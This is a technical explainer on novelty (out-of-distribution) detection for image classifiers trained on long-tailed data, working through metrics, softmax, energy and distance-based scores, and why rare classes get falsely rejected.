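# Novelty detection under class imbalance in deep neural networks

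## What are novelty scores, and what is a long-tailed training set?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. An ordinary classifier assigns one of its known classes to every input, so a network trained on animals will label a photograph of a shoe as an animal. A novelty detector can instead reject the input as unknown. This is harder to do well when the training set is imbalanced, with thousands of examples of some classes and a handful of others, because a genuine member of a scarce class may look only slightly more familiar to the network than an unknown object does.

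The snake photographs described in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), for example, include 6,472 images of the most frequent species and 5 of the least frequent. If a network trained on these images flags a new photograph of the five-image species as unknown, the error is a false rejection. A missed novelty occurs when the network gives a species absent from the training set the name of a known snake. Making the detector stricter reduces missed novelties but increases false rejections. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, counted both errors for several detectors trained on imbalanced images. Most false rejections were of images from the scarce classes, while the novel inputs that the detectors missed tended to receive the labels of the plentiful classes.

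An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the training classes, however rare that class is, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel, if it belongs to none of them. The five-image snake is therefore ID. A long-tailed training set has a few classes with many examples, called head classes, and many classes with few examples, called tail classes. The imbalance ratio, usually written ρ, is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, which is about 1,300 for the snakes.

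Researchers use several names for the task interchangeably, and those who study imbalanced training sets mostly write "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection". Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "novelty detection" only for the case of a single known class, and "open-set recognition" for training on some of a dataset's classes and testing on all of them. OOD detection covers the same multi-class problem as open-set recognition, but researchers commonly take the unknown inputs from a different dataset.

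### From an image to a decision

A deep classifier passes an image through a series of layers. The last layer before the output produces a vector, often of several hundred numbers, called the image's embedding. Training tends to place the embeddings of images from the same class near one another. The output layer turns the embedding into one number per class, called a logit. Usually, each class y has a weight vector, and its logit f_y is the dot product of that vector with the embedding. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

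A novelty score is a number, computed from the logits, the embedding or both, that is larger when the input looks more novel. The detector flags the input if the score is above a threshold and otherwise lets the classifier answer. Many papers flip the sign, so that large values mean "familiar". Operators normally choose the threshold from ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a high share of known inputs, because nobody can collect a representative sample of all novel inputs in advance. A score is called post-hoc if it needs only a trained network and no retraining.

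### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector because, if novel inputs are rare, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. Researchers mostly report two other quantities, and a list of ten scores is enough to compute both.

The snake classifier receives ten photographs. Four show common species and have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Two show rare species from the training set and have scores of 0.5 and 0.8. The other four show species absent from the training set and have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0.

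AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%. The list holds 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one novel and one ID photograph. The novel photograph scores higher in 22 of them. The other two pair the rare snake, at 0.8, with the novel photographs at 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or about 92%, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

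FPR95 is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Accepting five of the six known snakes would be only 83%, so the threshold has to rise to 0.8 to accept all six. The detector then also accepts the novel photographs at 0.6 and 0.7, which makes the FPR95 2/4, or 50%. The same ten scores therefore look excellent by AUROC but mediocre by FPR95. Without the known snake at 0.8, a single photograph of a rare species, the AUROC would be 100% and the FPR95 zero. On a real test set of thousands of images, the detector rejects 5% of the ID inputs at this threshold, and neither measure shows which classes those inputs came from.

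Papers also differ in which group the 95% refers to. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), it is the ID images, as above. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of the novel inputs and reports the share of ID inputs flagged along with them. On the snake list, that means flagging everything from 0.6 upwards, which catches all four unknown species and wrongly rejects one known snake in six. The FPR95 is then 17%, compared with 50% under the first convention. FPR95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define it the same way. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

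### Scores from the classifier's output

The oldest of the common scores for deep networks uses the classifier's own confidence. The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_y = exp(f_y) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a network assigns to any class, and its negative serves as a novelty score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this score on images, text and speech. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the score separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

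The probability is not a reliable estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct, though. The exponential grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits produces a probability near 1, and a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But a detector only has to rank inputs correctly, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was still 90% because real digits tended to receive even higher confidence.

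Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, traced part of the weakness to the normalisation, and proposed the energy score instead:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_j exp(f_j(x) / T)

T is a constant, the temperature, normally 1. The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax, and its largest term dominates it, so the energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit. Low energy suggests a familiar input and high energy a novel one. At T = 1 the two scores are linked by a simple identity:

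log(max softmax probability) = E(x) + largest logit

The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the energy and the top logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a larger top logit than novel ones, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and novel inputs. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image gets a softmax confidence of 1.0, and a photograph of a house number, which is novel to that network, gets 0.99. Their energies are −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to separate with a threshold.

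Averaged over six novel test sets, the energy score cut the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network, measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on images of textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Most of the gain is therefore near the strict threshold used for FPR95. The training loss alone does not determine the energy of any input, because adding the same constant to every logit shifts the energy by that constant but leaves the softmax probabilities and the usual training loss unchanged. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that energy is aligned in theory with the probability density of the inputs, so the measured results are the better reason for using the score.

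### Scores from distances between embeddings

A distance-based score ignores the output layer and measures how far the input's embedding lies from the embeddings of the training images. Using embeddings matters because two photographs of the same snake on different backgrounds can differ in nearly every pixel. Salehi and colleagues point out that samples that differ little in raw pixels can lie far apart in a learned representation.

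Methods differ in what they measure the distance to. Nearest-neighbour scores use individual training images. The k-th neighbour distance, for example, is the distance from the input's embedding to its k-th closest training embedding. Other scores summarise each class first, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to a class mean, scaled by the spread of the data in each direction. The detector takes the smallest value over all classes. *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) describes an early method for long-tailed data that also used the smallest distance to a class centre. The method beat the maximum softmax probability and several other detectors, but not the leading methods that came after it.

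Class size affects both families of scores. It affects the logits through training, since a network trained on 6,472 images of one species and 5 of another becomes biased toward the first. A distance score doesn't use the logits, but its reference points are the training images, and a tail class has very few of them.

### Outlier exposure and logit adjustment

Two training techniques come up often in work on novelty and imbalance, one built for novel inputs and the other for rare classes.

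Outlier exposure gives the network examples of things it should not recognise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and continued training it for ten epochs on two streams of images. On the ordinary training images the loss was the usual one. On an auxiliary set of unrelated images the loss rewarded an even spread of probability over all classes, 10% each if there are ten. The full objective is

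classification loss on ID images + λ · cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on outliers

with λ = 0.5 in the image experiments. The auxiliary images came from a large web collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, from which the experimenters removed every CIFAR picture, and the novel inputs at test time came from other sources. AUROC with the maximum softmax probability rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, the sister dataset with 100 classes.

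What the network learns from the outliers carries over to some other kinds of novelty. A network trained on house numbers and exposed to natural photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of input no better than before. They also say that under class imbalance the target for outliers could be the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution, though the uniform target worked well enough for their own datasets. Liu and colleagues adapt the technique to their energy score by penalising ID images whose energy rises above one margin and outliers whose energy falls below another.

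Logit adjustment concerns only the known classes. If 99% of the training images show one species, a classifier that always answers with that species has an error rate of 1% and is useless. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, therefore aim at the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the separate classes, so that the five-image snake counts for as much as the commonest one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given an image x is proportional to P(x | y) · P(y), where P(y) is the frequency of the class. Dividing by P(y) removes the advantage of the common classes, and on the scale of logits division becomes subtraction:

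predict the class with the largest f_y(x) − τ · log π_y

Here π_y is the share of training images that belong to class y, and τ sets the strength of the adjustment. The derivation gives τ = 1. If a head class has 5,000 images and a tail class has 50, their log frequencies differ by log 100, or about 4.6. If the head class's raw logit is 3 higher, then with τ = 1 the tail class's adjusted logit is about 1.6 higher.

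The correction can come after training, as above, or be part of the loss. To include it in the loss, the training procedure adds τ · log π_y to each logit before computing the softmax. The network then has to learn larger raw logits for rare classes to compensate, and at test time the raw logits need no adjustment. A more obvious remedy is to multiply the loss on each image by the inverse frequency of its class, but this stops moving the boundary between classes once the network fits every training image perfectly, because the loss is then zero for any class weights.

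Sources differ on how to set τ. Menon and colleagues tune it because the probabilities of real networks are badly calibrated. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) shows that the loss version is Bayes-consistent for the balanced error only if τ = 1. With other values, its best solution may not be the best classifier by that measure, even with unlimited data. Both can be right, since the theorem concerns an ideal limit and tuning compensates for flaws in finite networks. With either setting, the network still cannot answer "none of these", because logit adjustment only changes which known class the network picks.

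### How the long-tailed benchmarks are built

Natural long-tailed collections such as the snake photographs have a drawback for experiments, in that nobody can vary the imbalance while holding everything else fixed. Researchers therefore make long-tailed sets by discarding images from balanced ones. The artificially imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in common use go back to Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. Their class sizes fall exponentially. With K classes in order of size, class c keeps

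n_c = n_max · ρ^(−(c−1)/(K−1))

images. The first class keeps all n_max, the last keeps n_max/ρ, and each class is smaller than the one before by the same factor. *Dynamic Loss For Robust Learning* (2022) writes the same rule as n · μ^i and uses imbalance ratios of 10, 20, 50 and 100. Most experiments on novelty detection take 100.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At ρ = 100, the ten classes of its long-tailed version, CIFAR-10-LT, keep about 5,000, 2,997, 1,797, 1,077, 646, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50 images. The three largest classes hold nearly four fifths of the roughly 12,400 images that remain. CIFAR-100 starts with only 500 images per class, so the smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT has 5 images, and 30 of the 100 classes have fewer than 20. ImageNet-LT removes images from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, but keeps all 1,000 classes of the standard set.

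| Training set | Classes | Images in largest class | Images in smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 500 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 | 50 |

Only the training sets are long-tailed. The ID test images come from the original balanced sets, so every class counts equally in the results. The choice of tail classes is arbitrary. In CIFAR-10-LT, as Wang and colleagues note, the classes are ordered alphabetically, so airplanes have the most training images and trucks the fewest. A snake species with five pictures, by contrast, may have so few because it is rare, shy or easily confused with another species.

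For CIFAR-10-LT, Wang and colleagues take novel test inputs from six other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and collections of textures, house numbers and scenes. Methods that use outlier exposure commonly train on 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images. For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues took both the training outliers and the novel test set from a larger edition of ImageNet, using 517,711 images from 500 extra classes for training and 50,000 images from a further 1,000 classes for testing. Some images in the datasets used as novel data for CIFAR show CIFAR classes, so Wang and colleagues use a re-sorted version that counts each image as ID or novel according to what it depicts. The distinction can still be hard to draw. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks, which has 50 images in CIFAR-10-LT.

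## How does nearest-neighbour distance work, and where does class size enter it?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version of the k-th neighbour distance. It is a post-hoc score and doesn't assume that the embeddings of a class form any particular shape. Sun and colleagues tested it on balanced training sets, where each class supplies about the same number of reference images. A tail class in a long-tailed set may supply only five, so the distance from a new member of that class to its k-th neighbour depends on class size as well as on how familiar the image looks.

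### The algorithm

1. Pass every training image through the trained network and record its embedding. For the network that Sun and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, this is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Divide each embedding by its own length, so that it lies on a sphere of radius 1, and store the result. The stored embeddings form the bank.
3. For a new image, compute the embedding, normalise it in the same way and measure its distance to every embedding in the bank. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest. This number, r_k, is the novelty score.
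4. Flag the image if r_k is above a threshold, chosen so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

The search does not use class labels, so the score is the same whether the k nearest images all show one species of snake or k different species.

On a sphere of radius 1, the distance between two embeddings depends only on the angle θ between them:

distance² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Two embeddings are 0 apart if they point the same way, about 1.41 apart if they are at right angles, and 2 apart if they point in opposite directions.

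The main setting is k. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or odd training image can make a novel input look familiar, and a larger k makes the score less dependent on individual images. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the k nearest images worked about as well as using the distance to the k-th. The search is also fast. With the full ImageNet bank of over a million embeddings, scoring an image took 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 for the maximum softmax probability.

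### Why the embeddings need unit length

The method fails without normalisation. In a test on ImageNet, the detector accepted nearly every novel image without it, and adding it lowered the FPR95 by 61 points, to about 38%.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the raw embeddings being longer for ID images than for novel ones. Suppose that an ID image and its k-th neighbour both have embeddings of length 30, at an angle of 60°. The distance between them is 30. A novel image has an embedding of length 10, at an angle of 70° to its k-th neighbour, which has length 30. The distance here is 28.2, so the novel image is scored as more familiar even though its embedding is at a wider angle to its neighbour. After normalisation, the distances are 1.00 for the ID image and 1.15 for the novel one, so the novel image is correctly ranked as further from the training data.

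However, Müller and Hein (2025) examined a range of networks in *Mahalanobis++* and concluded that novel inputs don't always have shorter embeddings. They also found that embedding length distorts the Mahalanobis distance. In one network, lengths varied strongly between classes, and inputs with short embeddings received low novelty scores whether they were ID or novel. Normalising the embeddings first corrected much of this, so normalisation can help with Mahalanobis distance as well as nearest-neighbour distance.

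### Results on balanced training sets

Sun and colleagues compared neighbour distance with the Mahalanobis distance on networks trained with either the ordinary classification loss or a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the embeddings of images from the same class. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over five novel test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Training set | Training loss | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
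|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 29.15% | 37.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 11.07% | 16.52% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 54.68% | 87.43% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 38.47% | 63.24% |

Neighbour distance has the lower average in every row. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the Mahalanobis distance's assumption that the embeddings of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The embeddings they checked failed a statistical test of that assumption.

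The results varied a good deal between test sets, though. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance was better than neighbour distance on three of the five novel test sets. On house numbers, for instance, its FPR95 was 9.2%, against 28.0% for neighbour distance. Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two sets, reaching 83.5% on one set of scenes, where neighbour distance had 47.8%. For the ordinary ImageNet network, neighbour distance beat the energy score by about four points on average, but only because of texture images, where its FPR95 was 10.9% and the energy score's was 53.7%. The energy score was better on the other three sets.

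In 2022, neighbour distance was a strong method with uneven results, and it worked best with contrastive training. Several groups have since compared it with newer scores. *COMBOOD* (2026) describes it as the best post-hoc method in the evaluation by OpenOOD, a standard test suite, and claims to beat it in most cases. Müller and Hein ran sixteen scores on 44 ImageNet networks, and neighbour distance came tenth, with an average FPR95 of 48.9%. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did better, at 42.5%, and their normalised version better still, at 34.9%. On CIFAR-100, averaged over eight networks, the normalised version was again ahead at 44.1%, followed by neighbour distance at 50.9% and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance at 52.5%.

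Results from one network in the ImageNet comparison, a contrastively trained ResNet-50, suggest why the order changed. Sun and colleagues had obtained their best ImageNet results on this type of network. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 95.5% on raw embeddings and 44.5% on normalised ones, while neighbour distance, which always uses normalised embeddings, had 47.0%. Normalisation may therefore explain at least some of the early advantage of neighbour distance over Mahalanobis detectors.

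Neighbour distance does worse still when the novel inputs closely resemble the training classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that human annotators had assigned to an ImageNet class but that show something outside all 1,000 classes. Across eight networks, neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 75.3% to 91.5%, while the best detector for each network had an FPR95 of 64.4% to 80.2%. Even the maximum softmax probability did better than neighbour distance on seven of the eight. Recent claims of the best overall results also tend to come from the Mahalanobis family. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) claim the best overall results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a score that combines the distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of the distances to all class means.

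These rankings all come from balanced or nearly balanced training sets, so they can't show which score works best for rare classes. They are still a reason not to treat neighbour distance as the best available detector.

### From distance to density

Neighbour distance is also an estimate of density, or how closely the training embeddings are packed around a point. This is why the score works and why class size affects it.

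Draw a ball around a new embedding z and expand it until it contains k of the n embeddings in the bank. Its radius is then r_k, and it holds a share k/n of the bank. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and k = 50, that is 0.1%. The volume of the ball is c · r_k^d, where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant that depends only on d. An embedding of m numbers that has been scaled to unit length can move in only m − 1 directions, so d = m − 1. Dividing the share by the volume gives the estimated density:

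p(z) ≈ k / (c · n · r_k^d)

Solving for the distance gives

r_k ≈ (k / (c · n · p(z)))^(1/d)

A large distance therefore means a low density. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) derives the same relation for large n and small k/n. The ball must be small enough for the density inside it to be roughly constant.

Sun and colleagues cite a result on how fast the estimate approaches the true density, with an error bound that has two parts. One part grows with √(1/k) and reflects random variation in how many images fall near z. For k = 50 it is about 0.14. The other part grows with (k/n)^(1/d) and comes from the size of the ball. In high dimensions it hardly shrinks as k/n falls, and with k/n = 0.001 and d = 511 it is still 0.987. The bound holds only up to a constant and in the limit of large samples, so these numbers aren't error rates. But they show that 50,000 images are far too few to estimate a density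 accurately in 511 dimensions, unless the embeddings vary in many fewer directions than that.

The embeddings probably vary in fewer than 511 dimensions. Kim and Yoon build their method on neural collapse, a pattern in which long training draws the embeddings of each class toward the class mean and spaces the means evenly. The means of ten classes then span only nine dimensions. Complete collapse is rare in practice, but because training tends toward it, the effective value of d for CIFAR-10 may be closer to 10 than to 511.

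### The theorem and its assumption

Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r_k can give the same decisions as an ideal detector, under a particular assumption about novel inputs. They suppose that a share ε of the inputs at test time are novel and the rest are ID. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with embedding z is ID is

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) · p_in(z) / ((1 − ε) · p_in(z) + ε · p_out(z))

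Here p_in is the density of ID embeddings and p_out is the density of novel ones. The ideal detector accepts an input if this probability is at least a chosen threshold β.

Nobody knows p_out in advance. Sun and colleagues assume that novel inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID data are sparse, and absent elsewhere. So p_out equals a constant c₀ wherever p_in is below a cut-off, and zero everywhere else. The rule then reduces to a comparison of the ID density with a fixed number. The detector accepts the input if

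p_in(z) ≥ β · ε · c₀ / ((1 − β) · (1 − ε))

If one input in ten is novel and β is one half, the right-hand side is c₀/9. Replacing p_in(z) with its neighbour estimate turns the inequality into an upper limit on r_k, because the estimate falls steadily as r_k grows. By the theorem, the rule on the estimated probability and the rule on the distance accept exactly the same inputs.

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. It shows that the distance rule agrees with the *estimated* probability, so the rule is only as good as the density estimate. In practice ε and c₀ are unknown, so the theorem doesn't give a usable threshold.

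Critics have attacked the assumption that novel inputs are spread evenly. Lin and Gu give a one-dimensional counterexample in which ID and novel inputs both follow bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 respectively. The ID density is higher at 0 than at 1, so a density score treats 0 as more familiar. But the novel density is ten times the ID density at 0 and practically zero at 1, so an input at 0 is much more likely to be novel. Their remedy subtracts a second neighbour distance, measured to an auxiliary collection of text. On one dataset of digital-assistant requests, this reduced the FPR95 from 13.5% to 9.9%.

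Embeddings of real novel inputs also cluster, since those of unknown snakes resemble those of known snakes more than they resemble random points on a sphere. Even so, the theorem shows that a detector based on r_k rejects inputs that fall in sparse regions. It doesn't establish whether such inputs should count as novel, a question that is especially important for rare classes.

### A rarer class has a lower density

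The ID density p_in pools all the training classes, each weighted by its share π_y of the training images:

p_in(z) = Σ_y π_y · p(z | y)

Here p(z | y) is the density within class y alone. In CIFAR-10-LT, the airplane class has 5,000 images and the truck class has 50. If their embeddings formed clusters of the same shape and size, far apart, p(z | y) would be the same at matching points in the two clusters. But the pooled density would be 100 times lower in the truck cluster, because π_y is 100 times smaller for trucks. By the distance formula, r_k would then be 100^(1/d) times as large for a truck.

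| Dimensions d | Ratio of distances, rare class to common class |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.58 |
| 127 | 1.04 |
| 511 | 1.01 |

The last two rows correspond to embeddings of 128 and 512 numbers. Sun and colleagues use the 512-number layer for CIFAR-10. Their contrastive networks also have a 128-number output meant only for training, and the detector did worse on ImageNet with that output.

A difference of 4% or 1% in distance can still matter, because high dimensions compress every other difference in density as well. Suppose that at d = 127 a novel input lands where the density is ten times lower than in the airplane cluster. Its distance is larger than an airplane's by a factor of 10^(1/127), or 1.8%, while the truck's is larger by 3.7%, so the detector ranks the truck as more novel than the novel input. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, and by the formula that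 order is the same in any number of dimensions. Raising every distance to the power d would restore the full factor of 100 without changing any decision.

High dimensions also let a small difference in spread outweigh a large difference in class size. At d = 127, if the airplane cluster is 3.7% wider than the truck cluster in every direction, the truck cluster's relative density rises by a factor of 1.037^127, or about 100, which makes up for having a hundredth of the images. Real classes very likely differ in spread by more than that, so class sizes alone can't reliably predict false rejections. In 10 dimensions, the truck cluster would have to be about 37% narrower to compensate, so class size would matter much more. The strength of the effect in practice depends on an effective dimension that the formula doesn't supply.

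The formula can also be written in terms of a single class. In a region that belongs to class y alone, n · p_in(z) equals n_y · p(z | y), where n_y is the number of training images in the class. So

r_k ≈ (k / (c · n_y · p(z | y)))^(1/d)

If k stays fixed, adding more airplanes to the bank doesn't change the distances of trucks, which depend on the absolute number of trucks. Imbalance causes errors when those distances are compared with the distances of other inputs and with the threshold. If every class had 50 images, all ID distances would be large and the threshold would be high too. When most of the ID images used to set the threshold come from well-populated clusters, the threshold is lower and truck distances exceed it more often.

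In the extreme case, a detector could reject every image from the four smallest classes of CIFAR-10-LT and still accept 95% of ID images. This can happen if an operator sets the threshold on images drawn with the dataset's class frequencies, because those four classes make up 504 of about 12,400 images, or 4.1%. With equal numbers of calibration images per class, rejecting 5% of them could remove at most half of one class. A score like this would produce the pattern Liu and colleagues found, with most false rejections in the tail classes.

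### The k-th neighbour can belong to another class

The density formula assumes that density is roughly constant within the ball around z. A tail class can have too few images for this assumption to hold. If it has fewer than k images, the k-th neighbour of a new member must come from a different class, however well the network has learned the tail class.

This happens often with the published settings. In CIFAR-100-LT, class c has 500 · 100^(−(c−1)/99) images, counting from the largest class. Sun and colleagues use k = 200 for CIFAR-100. A class has fewer than 200 images if

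100^(−(c−1)/99) < 200/500, so c − 1 > 99 · log(2.5) / log(100) ≈ 19.7

Every class from the 21st onwards satisfies this, which makes 80 of the 100.

The value k = 200 was meant for a bank of 50,000 images, and CIFAR-100-LT has only about 10,850. Scaling k in proportion gives 200 · 10,850 / 50,000, or about 43. With k = 43, the same calculation gives c − 1 > 52.7, so the 47 classes from the 54th onwards still have fewer than 43 images each. Lowering k to 10 leaves 15 classes too small. Every class has enough images only when k is lowered to 5, and for the smallest class the fifth neighbour is then the most distant of its five images.

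The problem is less severe on CIFAR-10-LT. Its smallest class, trucks, has 50 training images, and Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A test truck's 50 nearest neighbours can therefore all be trucks only if every training truck is nearer than any other image. Scaling k in proportion to the smaller feature bank reduces it to about 12, and every class has more images than that.

In a small example of what goes wrong, the embeddings lie on a circle and distances are angles. A head class has six stored images, at 0°, 2°, 4°, 6°, 8° and 10°, and a tail class has two, at 60° and 64°. A new tail member arrives at 62° and a novel input at 35°.

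| Input | Distance at k = 1 | Distance at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New head member, at 5° | 1° | 3° |
| New tail member, at 62° | 2° | 52° |
| Novel input, at 35° | 25° | 27° |

With k = 1, the order is correct. With k = 3, the tail member's third neighbour is a head image 52° away, so the tail member looks nearly twice as novel as the novel input.

Moving the tail class further from the head class would raise its score at k = 3 even more. Once k exceeds the class size, r_k measures how far the class lies from neighbouring classes, so a tail class that the network separates cleanly from all others gets a high novelty score, while one that overlaps with a head class gets a low score. Good separation therefore increases false rejection here, although it normally helps a classifier.

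However, the detector can still work when the kth neighbour comes from another class. Sun and colleagues found that k = 1,000 worked best on ordinary ImageNet, where each class has only about 1,000 images, so the 1,000th neighbour of an ID image must often have come from another class. But ImageNet's classes are all about the same size, so the distances grew for all of them together. In CIFAR-100-LT with k = 200, an image's 200 nearest neighbours can all come from its own class if that class has 500 images, but at least 195 must come from other classes if it has only five.

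Choosing k on validation data may not solve the problem. If the validation images follow the training frequencies, most of them come from head classes, and a value of k that suits those classes can score best overall even if it works poorly for tail classes.

### A few examples cover a varied class poorly

With k = 1, a tail class always has enough images to supply the neighbour, but that neighbour may not be close, because a handful of images may not include anything similar to the new one.

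Suppose a snake species has 20 equally common appearances, which differ in colouring, age and posture, and images with the same appearance have nearby embeddings. If the bank holds n training images of the species, the chance that a new photograph shows an appearance missing from the bank is (1 − 1/20)^n. This is 77% for 5 images, 8% for 50 and practically zero for 500. Most new photographs of a species with 5 images would therefore have no close match. Their nearest neighbour would be either a snake of the same species with a different appearance or a snake of another species.

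A good network reduces the problem by mapping a class's different appearances to similar embeddings. If the class maps to nearly a single point, one stored image is enough to represent it. But the network learns from the training images which differences to ignore, and a tail class has few training images. The network may also fit five images closely without learning what they have in common. Their stored embeddings would then form a tight group, but new members of the class would fall outside it, so a tight group doesn't show that the bank represents the class well.

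A larger k makes coverage harder. A head class with 500 images and 20 appearances has about 25 images of each, so at k = 43 the search has to include other appearances. In a tail class, it has to include images from other classes. A smaller k therefore helps tail classes, but it makes the score depend more on individual images, including mislabelled ones.

### Why a random 1% of the bank is enough

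Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet bank, about ten images per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The average FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18% with the contrastively trained network, and fell slightly from 54.68% to 54.32% with the ordinary network. These small changes do not necessarily mean that small classes are no problem.

The density formula predicts this, since the distance depends on k / (n · p(z)). Dividing both k and n by 100 leaves k/n unchanged. Random sampling also leaves p(z) unchanged, because it removes about 99% of every class and so each class keeps its share of the bank. The typical distance should stay the same, and only its random variation should increase, since √(1/k) rises from about 0.03 to 0.32.

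Random sampling preserves the relative density of the classes, but a long-tailed set changes it. If one class keeps all its images and another keeps 1%, the density in the second falls by a factor of 100 relative to the first, and no single value of k can restore the ratio k/n_y for both. The ImageNet result shows that ten reference images per class can be enough on average, provided that every class has about ten and the network learned from the full training set. A direct test of imbalance in the bank would keep the network fixed and remove a different fraction of each class's reference images. Long-tailed benchmarks are harsher because they discard images before training, so the tail classes have fewer reference points in the bank and the network also learns them from fewer examples.

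## Can density alone tell a rare class from a new one?

Neighbour distance is a rough estimate of density, and it is rougher for a class with only a handful of images. But even a detector that used the exact density of ID inputs could reject every member of a rare class, because the class's rarity makes the density around its members low.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose that each embedding is a single number z. A head class supplies 99% of the ID inputs, and its members follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A tail class supplies the other 1%, and its members follow a curve of the same width centred on 6. The two classes are easy to tell apart, since a boundary at 3 puts 99.9% of each on the correct side. The ID density is

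p_in(z) = 0.99 · φ(z) + 0.01 · φ(z − 6)

where φ is the standard bell curve, with a peak of 0.399. The density therefore peaks at 0.395 in the head class and at 0.004 in the tail class.

The detector accepts an input if its density is above a threshold, chosen to accept 95% of all ID inputs. It can do so without accepting any of the tail class, by accepting 96% (0.95/0.99) of the head class. Those head members lie between −2.05 and 2.05. The threshold is the density at either end of that range, 0.048, which is twelve times the highest density in the tail class. Of 10,000 ID inputs, the detector rejects about 400 of the 9,900 head members and all 100 tail members.

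If each class instead has a weight of one half in the density and everything else stays the same, both peaks are 0.199. A threshold of 0.029 accepts everything within 1.96 of either centre, which is 95% of each class. Of the same 10,000 inputs, the detector now rejects about 495 head members and 5 tail members. The total is still 500, but rejections have shifted from the tail class to the head class.

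More data of the same kind wouldn't determine which weights to use. With a million training examples, the tail class would have 10,000, enough to estimate its density accurately, but the estimate would still peak at 0.004.

Equal weights have a cost, because the detector accepts a wider part of the line. The accepted region grows from 4.1 to 7.8 units. If novel inputs are spread evenly between −7 and 13, missed novelties rise from about 21% to 39%. The AUROC for the same novel inputs also depends on which ID inputs they are compared with:

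| ID test inputs | Density with 99:1 weights | Density with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Head class only | 92% | 84% |
| Tail class only | 60% | 84% |
| 99% head, 1% tail | 92% | 84% |
| Half head, half tail | 76% | 84% |

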